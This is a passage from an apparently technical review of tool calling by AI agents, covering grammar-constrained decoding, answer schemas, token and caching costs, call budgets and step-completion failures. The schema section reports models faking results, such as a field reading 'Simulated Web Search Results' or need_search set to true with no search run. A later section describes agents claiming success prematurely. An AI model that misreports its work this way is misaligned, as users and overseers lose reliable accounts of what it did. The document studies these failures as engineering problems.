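The proof assumes conditions that an agent may not meet. The reasoning has to be the same with and without the mask, and this condition fails if the grammar is already active while the model reasons. The grammar also has to permit the right answer, and there has to be only one acceptable way to write that answer. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect, which is reasonable if a program has to read it. A more lenient scorer would give the unmasked model credit for answers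 that the grammar forbids.

These conditions probably explain the 1.6-point drop in *The Format Tax*. *The Format Tax* applied the grammar to the whole response, including any reasoning, and its scoring accepted answers from text that didn't parse. A lower score with a mask in such a test doesn't contradict the proof.

Verma (2026) disputes that the prompt is the main cause, in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Differences in software may explain some of the disagreement. Verma cites a comparison in which a reasoning model's score on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points depending on which of five programs ran it, even with the same prompts and hardware. A decoder effect of a few points measured with one program may therefore be absent in another.

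### Valid calls with wrong contents

Enforcing valid output can make a small model's errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic tasks, either asking for JSON in the prompt or enforcing a schema with a single answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

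The drop in correct answers matters less for an agent than it seems, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed JSON that a program couldn't use. The rates of correct, usable answers were nearly equal in the two modes, at 12.0% and 11.0%. In two-step arithmetic, the models got 32.2% right without enforcement, but only 3.3% were both right and usable. With enforcement, 5.3% were right, and all of those were usable. The schema had no field for working, which may be why so many correct answers were lost. The increase in valid but wrong outputs is more serious, because a malformed output triggers an error that the scaffold can act on, whereas a valid one goes straight to the tool.

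Enforcement made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate because the model was so poor at writing JSON unaided. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested as a boundary case, lost 15.3 points of accuracy.

In Ray's test on calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn each request into a tool call with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of 200 calls were correct, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all of the wrong calls had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid call for 180 minutes.

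Masking alone probably did not cause this. Every call was valid in both modes, so there were no invalid calls for the mask to remove. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, a grammar that permitted all those calls would have left the correct ones correct. Either something else differed between the two modes, such as the prompt, or the grammar was narrower than the validator. For instance, a grammar may require one field order or spacing where the validator accepts any. The model would then have had to write calls in an arrangement it was less likely to produce unconstrained. A dashboard that tracked only validity would have shown 100% for both modes.

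Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". In the calendar test, the result stayed at 91.5% when ordinary code converted the model's unconstrained JSON into the required object.

### An answer schema that blocks tool calls

The grammar can also exclude the right action. Developers often want an agent's final answer in a fixed format, such as an object with a reaction energy and its units, so they switch on an answer schema for the whole run. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report that an agent with such a schema had stopped calling tools in a production system.

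The researchers tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters on business research tasks that required outside information, with five runs per condition. With tools and no answer schema, every run included a tool call. With only the schema, the models generally wrote valid answers, so they could call tools and follow the schema separately. When they had both tools and the schema, no run included a tool call. Five runs per condition would be too few to measure a small effect, but a drop from 100% to 0% in all six models leaves little doubt that adding the schema stopped the tool calls.

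The cause was mechanical, at least in the Qwen models. Li and colleagues traced the process through SGLang, a program for running open models, and checked which tokens the compiled schema permitted:

| Token | Start of the answer | At a field name | At a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | permitted | blocked | blocked |
| `"` | blocked | permitted | permitted |
| `<` | blocked | blocked | blocked |

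Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. The answer grammar does not permit `<` in any state, so the model could not call a tool, however likely it was to do so without the grammar. Schemas with as few as one to three fields had the same effect. Neither telling the model in the prompt to use a tool nor setting the interface to require a tool call helped. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also made no difference, as one would expect, because training changes the model's probabilities but the mask still sets the probability of `<` to zero.

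The models sometimes wrote misleading output instead. Some returned empty lists, one filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and another output set `need_search` to true although no search took place. A chemist's agent in this position could return a reaction energy in the right units without running a calculation.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem with two passes. In the first, the model uses its tools, with no answer schema, until it has the information it needs. In the second, it has no tools and writes the answer from the collected results, following the schema. In their production system, this raised the share of runs with tool calls from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per run, and all answers stayed valid. This takes at least one more request to the model, which has to read the original task and all the tool results again.

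The same division helps with reasoning. A first pass can solve the problem in ordinary text and a second can put the answer into JSON, though Nguyen and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the number of tokens. They also tested a single-pass version that added fewer than 15 tokens. In that version, the model reasons freely until it produces a designated trigger token, which activates the grammar.

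### Declining to call a tool

An agent should call no tool when none of its tools can answer the question. If it always picks one, it will at best waste a call and at worst treat an irrelevant result as evidence. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a list of permitted tool names makes small models worse at declining to call a tool, even when the list includes "None".

The test had 200 pairs of items. The two items in a pair had the same user request, and each listed ten candidate tools, but only one of the lists included a suitable tool. Three Qwen3 models answered each item in English and Korean under three conditions, always with the same prompt. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens freely. In the second, it had to stop at the end of the first line. In the third, a grammar also limited the line to one of the ten tool names or "None". A grammar determines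 both which tokens the model may use and when it must stop, and the second condition makes it possible to separate these two effects.

| English items, % correct | Free | One line | One line with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining, 0.6B | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| Declining, 1.7B | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| Declining, 4B | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| Right tool, 0.6B | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Right tool, 1.7B | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
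| Right tool, 4B | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |

The smallest model's score on declining was 29.5 points lower with the grammar than with free writing, the worst result in the study. Across both languages, declining became significantly worse in four of the six model-language combinations and significantly better in none. Where a tool was needed, the grammar helped every time. The 4B model's jump from 12.9% partly reflects the scoring, because its free answers often named several tools, which Lee counted as wrong. The grammar raised the average score over both kinds of item by 7.7 points, but whether it helps overall depends on how often an agent should decline.

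The third condition revealed two opposing effects on the smallest model's Korean items. Having to stop after one line lowered the score on declining by 20.0 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5, so a comparison of free writing with the grammar would have found almost no effect. Most of the grammar's improvement came from making answers readable. Across all models, it turned 698 failures to decline into correct answers, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer before.

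In English, the grammar alone lowered the 1.7B model's score by 24.0 points, from 74.5% to 50.5%, although the model could still answer "None". This drop is compatible with the proof of Nguyen and colleagues because Lee accepted any answer in which "None" came before the name of a tool, whereas the grammar permitted only the bare word. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing "The answer is None", a 20% chance of writing just "None", and a 30% chance of naming a tool. Without the grammar, it declines 70% of the time. The grammar blocks the first wording and rescales the other probabilities, so the model writes "None" 40% of the time and names a tool 60% of the time. The exact string "None" is now twice as likely, as the proof requires, but the model declines less often.

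So, apart from small numerical differences between runs, the grammar cannot have spoilt any item on which the model would have written the bare "None" in the permitted form. The lost items must be ones where the model declined in some other way. An exploratory analysis by Lee supports this. When the grammar removed more than about 48% of the probability at the first token, the amount removed strongly predicted the loss, but below that threshold the two were unrelated.

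However, Lee's main test was unusual in having the models complete raw text, without the chat format their developers intended or any reasoning beforehand. In the chat format, the two larger models declined more accurately when unconstrained, but they tended to start by repeating the cue "tool:", so nearly all of the first token's probability was on text the grammar would block. A scaffold that applies such a list to a chat model's first token may therefore distort its choices more than Lee's main test did.

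These results depend on what the grammar blocks and when it is active. If it only prevents syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, it preserves the model's choice and makes it readable. If it is active while the model reasons, it can change the choice. If it blocks the only token that starts a tool call, even a capable model can't call the tool. A scaffold can avoid the last two problems by letting the model reason before the grammar starts and by checking that the grammar allows every action the task may need, such as another tool call, a final answer or a refusal. The method field in the reaction-energy example could permit a third value, "other", which would return an error listing the available methods. An agent that chose M06-2X could then give a valid response without naming a method it had not chosen.

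### Renaming tools to suit small models

Small models often call tools that don't exist because they use names that were common in their training data. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) change the schema instead of blocking those names. Their method gives the model a tool's description and prompts it 32 times for a name. It then picks the suggestion with the most near-duplicates among the others, on the assumption that the model repeats names that are most familiar from training. "Figlet", a tool that draws text in large letters, became "ascii_converter". The method renames parameters in the same way, leaves the descriptions unchanged and needs no training.

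On two benchmarks, this improved the choice of tools by up to 17 points for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%. The success rate on complete tasks improved much less, rising from 9.7% to 11.1% for the same model on the retail tasks of τ-bench. Larger models gained less on average, presumably because they copy unfamiliar names more reliably. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 75.2% to 74.3% on one test of single calls, though GPT-4.1-mini gained 12 points on tasks that needed more than one tool.

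Lee, Song and colleagues also tried constrained decoding with a list of permitted tool names:

| % correct | Right tool: free → list | Declining: free → list | Declining: list and new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 65.7 | 83.6 → 60.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 78.1 | 78.3 → 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 → 62.9 | 43.6 → 72.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 → 64.8 | 53.5 → 66.2 | 66.3 |

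The list helped every model find the right tool, especially the two Qwen models, which had made many formatting errors. Its effect on declining was mixed. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost 23 points, even though "None" was permitted, and new names accounted for more than half of that loss. Both Llama models improved, but they had started out much worse at declining and so had more to gain. The same pattern appears in the later study of declining.

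Forcing the model to write a valid tool name helped much less with the arguments. With the list, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool in 78.1% of cases, but both the right tool and the right set of parameters in only 31.4%.

### Larger models and strict modes

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The mathematics holds for a model of any size, but the feasible mass varies between models. A model that has learned a provider's tool format gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens, so the mask rarely changes its output.

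The few results on closed models fit this expectation. *The Format Tax* tests three recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, and none lost accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. With the providers' own JSON enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.6 points on average and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4.3. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy changed by −2.0 to +4.4 points, depending on the task. But when a grammar forced GPT-5.4-nano to write its mathematics answers in XML, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only asked for XML. It seems safest to use enforcement only for JSON, the format for which providers have built it. These three are the smaller and cheaper models in their families, so the evidence doesn't cover frontier models.

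Whether tool calls are blocked, by contrast, depends on the software and not on the model's ability. The 397-billion-parameter model failed as completely as the 20-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model that Li and colleagues tested, called tools in every run with the answer schema on, which suggests that OpenAI's software allows tool calls under an answer schema. Anyone who runs an open model can check for the problem in a few minutes by switching on the answer schema and counting the tool calls.

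No one has yet tested how current frontier models decline when restricted to a list of permitted names. In English, the loss for Lee's models compared with free writing shrank from 29.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 8.8 at 4 billion. Three sizes of one model family are too few to extrapolate from, and frontier models normally reason before they call a tool, which Lee's models could not do.

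Providers now offer constrained decoding as a "strict" mode for tool calls. It guarantees that a finished call has the declared field names, the right types, and one of the listed values wherever the schema has a list. This removes most of the interface errors that a validator would otherwise catch. The guarantee covers only the part of JSON Schema that the provider enforces, so numerical limits may still need a separate check. The mask ensures that the tokens so far could belong to a valid call, but if the reply reaches the length limit before the call is finished, the scaffold receives an incomplete object. Strict mode also does not prevent semantic errors, such as a force threshold in the wrong unit.

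## What each tool call costs

For each tool call, the provider charges for every token the model reads, including the tool descriptions and the history of the run, and the model needs time to write the call. The tool then takes time to run, and it may carry a fee or occupy a computer for hours. In a laboratory, a call can also use up part of a sample, reagents and instrument time. An agent can repeat a failed database query with little time or money, but it can't restore its only sample after heating it to the wrong temperature.

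For costs that have a price, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, use a simple sum:

cost = cost of tokens + Σ cᵢPᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The two parts are linked, because the model has to read whatever a call returns. Either part can dominate. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a web search at one cent, as much as 2,500 input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. A geometry optimisation that occupies a cluster node overnight can easily cost more than all the tokens in the run.

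### How the input grows with the number of turns

The scaffold sends the whole history again on every turn, so the input grows faster than the number of turns. Let F be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, which contains the instructions, the task and the tool descriptions. Let g be the number of tokens that each turn adds, mainly the model's call and the tool's output. The model then reads F tokens on the first turn, F + g on the second and F + (t − 1)g on turn t. Over n turns this adds up to

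nF + g(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nF + g·n(n − 1)/2.

With F = 12,000 and g = 1,500, a run of 20 turns takes 240,000 + 285,000 = 525,000 input tokens. A run of 40 turns takes 480,000 + 1,170,000 = 1,650,000 tokens, so doubling the turns roughly triples the input.

A long tool output adds more input tokens the earlier it arrives, because the model processes it again on every later turn. In a 40-turn run, a 10,000-token log file adds 370,000 input tokens if the agent opens it on turn 3, but only 20,000 if the agent opens it on turn 38.

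### What prompt caching changes

Most of this input is text that the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed text and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. Over n turns, the agent writes F + (n − 1)g tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Writing to the cache costs $5 per million if the text is to stay there for five minutes and $8 if it is to stay for an hour. The run with F = 12,000 and g = 1,500 would then have these input costs:

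| Input cost, Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $2.10 | $6.60 |
| Five-minute cache, all tools fast | $0.30 | $0.67 |
| Five-minute cache, all tools slower than five minutes | $2.63 | $8.25 |
| One-hour cache, all tools faster than an hour | $0.42 | $0.88 |

Caching cuts the cost of the shorter run by a factor of seven and that of the longer one by a factor of ten. The quadratic term remains, but it costs a twentieth as much. Output then becomes a substantial part of the bill. If the model writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens that each turn adds, its output costs another $0.20 over 20 turns, and long reasoning can cost much more.

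The third row matters for science because simulations often run longer than five minutes. By the time the result arrives, the cache has expired, and the agent pays to write the whole prompt again. The five-minute cache then costs more than no cache, and the one-hour version is the better choice.

Caching also works only while the start of the prompt stays the same. If the scaffold edits an early message or changes the list of tools at the top, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) points out that cached text still takes up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

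### Tool descriptions, and loading them on demand

Tool descriptions alone can be much longer than the 12,000 tokens in the example. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that 58 tools from five servers take about 55,000 tokens, and that one internal set took 134,000. GitHub's 35 tools average about 740 tokens each, and Slack's 11 tools about 1,900. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* reports that the descriptions of all available tools at PayPal came to 140,200 tokens, which is 70% of a 200,000-token context window but only 14% of the million-token window that most current Claude models have.

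Some larger figures in circulation need more careful reading. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) estimates that 120 tools use 1.42 million tokens over 30 turns, by multiplying an assumed 395 tokens per tool by the number of tools and turns. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) traces the popular claim that tools offered through the Model Context Protocol take 35 times as many tokens as command-line tools to a practitioner benchmark. The benchmark's authors attributed the result to large tool catalogues and many calls, both of which raise nF under any protocol.

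A scaffold can avoid most of this by loading descriptions on demand. The model starts with only a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. When it needs another, it searches the catalogue, and the scaffold adds the full descriptions of the best matches to the context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the typical reduction at over 85%, with three to five tools loaded per request. It also warns that Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 of them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, searching raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Current models may gain even less than Opus 4.5 did.

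Caching has weakened the financial case for trimming tool descriptions. Removing 85% of a 55,000-token set of descriptions would save $3.74 over 20 turns of Claude Opus 5.5 without caching, but only $0.41 with it. Accuracy and space in the context window are now better reasons to trim them.

The main risk is that the agent doesn't find the tool it needs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that matches search keywords against tool names and descriptions. With plain keyword matching, an agent that searched for "minimise energy" would miss the geometry tool from the earlier example, whose name and description contain neither word. It might then conclude that no such tool exists, or write its own. Every search also takes an extra round trip to the model. Anthropic notes that the agent has to search again if the scaffold has since condensed the messages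 in which it found a tool. It also notes that loading all the tools at the start is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten.

Loaded tools accumulate over a long session unless something removes them. Lumer, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MemTool*, let models add and remove tools over 100 consecutive user requests, with a catalogue of 5,000 servers. Reasoning models removed 90% to 94% of the tools they no longer needed, but medium-sized models removed 0% to 60%. A fixed workflow that pruned the list before every request worked for all models, but a model that had started on a request could not search for a tool the workflow had missed.

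### Keeping results out of the history

Calling tools from code reduces g rather than F, because only what the model's program prints enters the history. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, this lowered average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. It also saves time, because a program can make 20 calls in one model turn instead of 20.

The model cannot react to results it doesn't see. Suppose the agent writes a program that optimises ethylene, hydrogen and ethane, computes their energies and prints the difference. If the program ignores the field `converged`, the agent receives only that difference and has no sign that the ethane run stopped early. But a program can also check convergence more dependably than a model reading the output, because one line that stops the program when `converged` is false will work every time, for all three molecules. The agent has to anticipate the problem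 when it writes the program, so the method suits familiar failures better than surprising ones. Anthropic advises against this method when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

The scaffold can also shorten the history by deleting old tool outputs or replacing them with a summary. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* presents its own tools for this as a way to avoid choosing between cutting transcripts and accepting worse performance. If a summary of 3,000 tokens replaces the history after 20 of 40 turns, the run needs about 1.15 million input tokens, including the request that produces the summary, instead of 1.65 million. At cached prices, though, the run still costs about 64 cents instead of 67, because the model has to write the summary and the cache has to store it. A summary may be necessary to fit a long run into the context window,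 but it is hardly worth making to save money, and it can lose details that matter later, such as the unit of a threshold or a warning from the third step.

Parallel calls save time and tokens. The reaction-energy example needs nine calls: three to build the structures, three to optimise them and three to compute energies. If the agent makes them one at a time and then writes its answer, it takes ten turns and reads 187,500 tokens. If it sends each group of three together, it takes four turns and reads 75,000. If enough processors are free, the wait for each group also falls from the sum of the three running times to the longest of them.

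However, the agent commits to all three calls before it sees any results. If it gives the force threshold in the wrong unit, it repeats the mistake for all three molecules, when it might have noticed after the first. This wastes computing time in simulations, and with physical samples it may be better to run one first.

### Too many calls and too few

The surest way to save would be to make only the calls that help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can do this in *To Call or Not to Call*. They had seven models describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, and another model scored the descriptions for factual accuracy. Each model described each entity once without web search, once with a required search and once when it could choose whether to search. Comparing the first two scores for each entity shows where a search would have helped. The percentages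 in the table are the shares of entities for which the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

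Mistral never searched, and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as it should have, but for the wrong entities, so it did no better than it would have without searching. Counting calls alone would not have revealed this.

The hindsight column is an upper limit that no agent could reach, since it uses the better of two answers, chosen after both scores are known. Part of the gap is luck, because GPT-5.5 sampled its answers with some randomness, and the better of two random scores tends to be higher than either one on average, even if searching makes no difference.

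An unnecessary tool call can make an answer worse as well as waste money. Requiring GPT-OSS-120B to search worsened 32% of the answers that had been good without a search, and improved 44% of those that had been poor or moderate. Several models also called a calculator, which was free and always right, for almost every multiplication, including those they could do without it.

Developers can increase a model's tool use with even a light instruction to investigate with the tools before responding, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. But this doesn't necessarily help the model choose which calls to make. Wu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activations to predict whether the model could answer unaided. When searches were limited to 40% of the entities, giving them to the entities with the greatest predicted need raised one Qwen3 model's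 score from 0.74 to 0.78.

Predicting whether a call would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses the result. Agents in science have to make this prediction all the time. A chemist's agent may correctly predict that it can't calculate an energy without a tool, but still be unable to predict whether a method that needs more compute would change the answer.

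### Telling an agent its remaining budget

An agent usually doesn't know how many tool calls it has made or how many more it may make. Liu, Wang and colleagues added a short note after every tool result that listed the calls used and the calls remaining for each tool. They tested this on web research questions with Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models from 2025.

With a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits, a ReAct agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question and answered 12.6% of questions correctly. It often stopped because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. With the note and a budget of ten calls per tool, it answered 12.8% correctly, made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less than with the full budget and no note. With the note and the full budget, it answered 14.6% correctly.

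The note raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so the effect is probably real. But the gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points over three runs, and some are within the variation between runs. The note also doesn't always save money. With the same budget of ten, the agent with the note spent 6.8 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the agent without it, because the agent with the note used more of its budget.

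Agents can overspend even when they know their budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) assigned random prices of 5 to 50 units to the tools in a benchmark of 765 tasks, set a budget of 50 units per task and counted any run that exceeded it as a failure. They gave each agent the prices and a running total of its spending. GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%, often through repeated retries.

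| Tasks solved within budget | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Told prices and spending | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple enforcement by the scaffold | 44.9–53.0% | 52.8–57.7% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Three existing methods in which software blocked unaffordable calls did better than only giving the agent information. INTENT, which Liu, Tian and colleagues propose, also uses a trained model to simulate the rest of the agent's plan before each call, assuming that every call works. The software then divides the price of each planned call by its estimated chance of success, since a call that costs 10 units and works half of the time will cost 20 on average if the agent retries until it succeeds. If the total of these adjusted prices is too high, the software blocks the next call and shows the agent the projected plan.

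INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent without price information, so it makes sense only where tools cost much more than tokens. That is often true of simulations and nearly always of laboratory work. The calculation assumes that each retry has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for an agent that keeps resending the same faulty input. Both models were small, and larger current models may follow a stated budget more closely.

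### What two scientific systems spent

Few published accounts report what a scientific agent costs to run. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the costs for a catalysis research assistant built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. A supervising agent passes each request to one of six others, which search the literature, analyse data, run simulations, track nanoparticles in videos, suggest experiments or propose hypotheses.

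The system cost about $1,500 a month. Roughly half of that paid for a keyword index of the researchers' data, and about $200 paid for a file-upload service that few people wanted to use. For 100 users, Acharya and colleagues estimate $1,750 a month, give or take $250. Much of the bill therefore went on infrastructure that costs money even when nobody asks a question, so making fewer tool calls would have saved little of that money.

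The cost of a correct result can't be calculated because there is no count of correct results in daily use. The assistant successfully completed 97.5% of 120 test requests, but any reply counted as a success if it arrived within ten minutes, was not empty and was not a refusal. The supervisor chose the right agent in 90% of cases, but in only 15 of 20 for simulations. On ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, the assistant answered 90.5% of 2,786 questions and had an overall score of 61% correct.

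The other system made a more useful saving by running fewer simulations. In *State Machine Structured Agents for Physical Science Reasoning*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper, Millison, Sleeman and colleagues studied when the Atlantic's overturning circulation shuts down in a simplified ocean model. Their agent, based on Qwen-32B and GPT-4o-mini, kept a structured record of its goal, assumptions, results and errors, and consulted it before every step. They compared it with an agent that had the same tools but passed results along only as text, and with an oceanographer's usual search over a grid of values.

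Over ten questions, the grid search needed 208 simulations and the agent with the record needed 42. The agent without the record timed out on two questions and used 87 simulations on the other eight, compared with 34 for the agent with the record. Its logs show that it often reran configurations whose results were still in its context, which explains much of the difference.

The agent with the record matched the grid search on only five of the ten questions, though. On three of those five, both found no change, which an agent would also report if it had tested too few values to find one. On one of the other five, it gave the opposite answer. So some of the saving probably came from searching less thoroughly. A grid search is also an inefficient baseline for finding a single threshold. Given a value on each side of the threshold, a search that tests the midpoint halves the interval with each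 simulation, so ten simulations narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. Millison and colleagues suggest adding classical search methods. The comparison between the two agents is better evidence than the grid comparison that the record helps, although it rests on ten questions and older models.

### How saving calls can make a run less reliable

Most scaffolds limit the number of turns to control costs, but a limit close to the minimum number of calls saves very little money and turns many recoverable errors into failed runs. Suppose a procedure needs 20 successful calls, and each call has an independent 10% chance of failing and has to be repeated if it does. With a limit of 20 calls, the agent finishes only if every call succeeds, which happens in 12% of runs. With a limit of 22 it finishes in 62% of runs, and with 25 in 97%. At the cached prices above, the input for 25 turns costs 38 cents,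 compared with 30 cents for 20. Real failures are less independent than this, and an agent stuck in a loop would only waste the extra turns.

Pressure to save calls can also discourage checking. An agent with two calls left will tend to compute the next energy, which visibly advances the task, and skip the log file, which usually just confirms what the agent already assumed. The main results of both budget studies count checks together with all other calls, so we cannot tell from them how often this happens.

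A limit on the total number of calls makes the problem worse, because every call counts the same. In the 20-turn run, one more turn to read a log costs less than three cents, including the model's output, but it uses up as much of the limit as an overnight optimisation. Giving each tool its own budget, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did in their experiments, avoids this. A scaffold could strictly limit new optimisations and still let the agent read log files almost freely.

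## Deciding whether a step is finished

Cheap log reads help only if the agent decides to make them. That choice is part of the step decision after every observation, which can go wrong in four ways, shown here with the reaction-energy example:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Advancing too early | The optimiser returns `converged: false` for ethane, and the agent computes an energy from that structure. |
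| Repeating a finished step | The optimisation of hydrogen has converged, and the agent runs it again. |
| Stopping too early | The optimiser runs out of steps, and the agent ends the run, although resuming the calculation would have worked. |
| Carrying on after the end | The agent has the reaction energy in the right units and keeps recomputing it. |

Premature completion means treating a step or task as finished when it isn't. An agent can do this by moving to the next step too early, or by ending the run early and claiming success. These errors tend to be more serious than repeating a finished step or carrying on after the end, because they can produce a wrong number that looks right. Unnecessary work mostly wastes computing time, though in a laboratory it can use up the sample.

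### Formal definitions

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define three of these failures formally, so that software can look for them in the record of a run. They treat the run as a series of steps n₁, n₂, … and use judging functions, which are yes-or-no questions that a language model answers about particular steps:

- Termination miss: there is a final output n_f with |N_post| > 0 and continued(n_f, N_post), where N_post is the set of the agent's steps after that output.
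- Premature termination: not goalMet(output_last, endReq(H)), where endReq(H) is the set of end requirements extracted from the history H.
- Step loop: there is a t with loopRepeat(Aₜ, Bₜ), where Aₜ = (nₜ₋ₖ, …, nₜ₋₁) and Bₜ = (nₜ, …, nₜ₊ₖ₋₁) are neighbouring groups of k steps. The function is true if the second group repeats the first without progress.

These definitions leave gaps. A termination miss requires a final output, so it doesn't cover an agent that has reached the goal but never gives an answer. The function goalMet compares the last output with the requirements in the instructions, and a reaction energy from unconverged ethane could satisfy all of them. Advancing too early isn't defined separately, and the closest match is part of what Bi and colleagues call a context miss, in which the agent reaches a definite conclusion that the history doesn't support.

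Applying the definitions is also difficult. Bi and colleagues inserted known failures into 303 runs and tested their structured method on them. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the method identified the right type of failure in about 45% of runs, compared with 18% to 19% for GPT-5.1 without it. The judge could read the complete record, whereas an agent has to decide whether a step is finished during the run.

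### Why the evidence is hard to read

A normal return from a tool, like `status: finished` in the example, shows only that the program ran, not that the step succeeded. The optimiser also returns `converged`, but many tools return nothing comparable.

The criterion for success is often unstated, too. Even `converged: true` may not be enough for ethane. When the hydrogen atoms at the two ends of the molecule line up, the forces that would rotate the ends vanish by symmetry. An optimiser that starts from this arrangement can stay there and report convergence, although rotating the ends would lower the energy. A chemist can detect this by calculating the molecule's vibrational frequencies, one of which will be imaginary. The procedure in the example specifies only convergence, so the agent has to infer whether the step includes this check.

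The evidence may also be far back in the history. If the agent optimises ethane on turn 3 and subtracts the energies on turn 18, the word "false" may be thousands of tokens away, or a summary may have dropped it. Bi and colleagues' definition of a context miss also covers agents that claim information is missing when it is in the history.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would be slow, so the agent needs a rule for when to check. Let q be the probability that the step has gone wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss from advancing with the error, and c the cost of the check. The agent should check before advancing if

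q·d·L > c.

Suppose 10% of optimisations like this one end in a wrong structure. A frequency calculation takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of these errors, and an error that gets through wastes 50 minutes of later work. Then

q·d·L = 0.10 × 0.8 × 50 minutes = 4 minutes,

which is twice the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is 5 minutes. With it, the total is 3 minutes: 2 for the check and 1 for the errors it misses. The check stops being worthwhile if q falls below 5%. For hydrogen, where q might be 0.1%, the product is about 2 seconds, and the agent should move on. Reading a field that the tool has already returned costs almost nothing, so the agent should always do that.

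L depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. Similarly, an ethane structure may be good enough for a rough estimate but need a check before the agent starts a week of simulations from it.

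The rule above assumes that a check never raises a false alarm. Wang and colleagues analyse a check that can be wrong in both directions, and prove that as the stakes rise, the best decision can change from acting to checking to declining to act. For the chemist, declining means redoing the optimisation from a better starting structure, which we assume takes 20 minutes and always works. If the check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time for good and bad structures alike, and q and c stay the same, the agent should advance without checking when L is below 90 minutes, check when L is between 90 and 640 minutes, and redo the optimisation without checking when L is higher. In the lowest range, the check would send too many good structures back. In the highest, even a structure that passes is too risky, because 2.7% of those are still wrong. Because of the false alarms, the agent should now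 advance without checking when the loss is 50 minutes, which reverses the earlier result.

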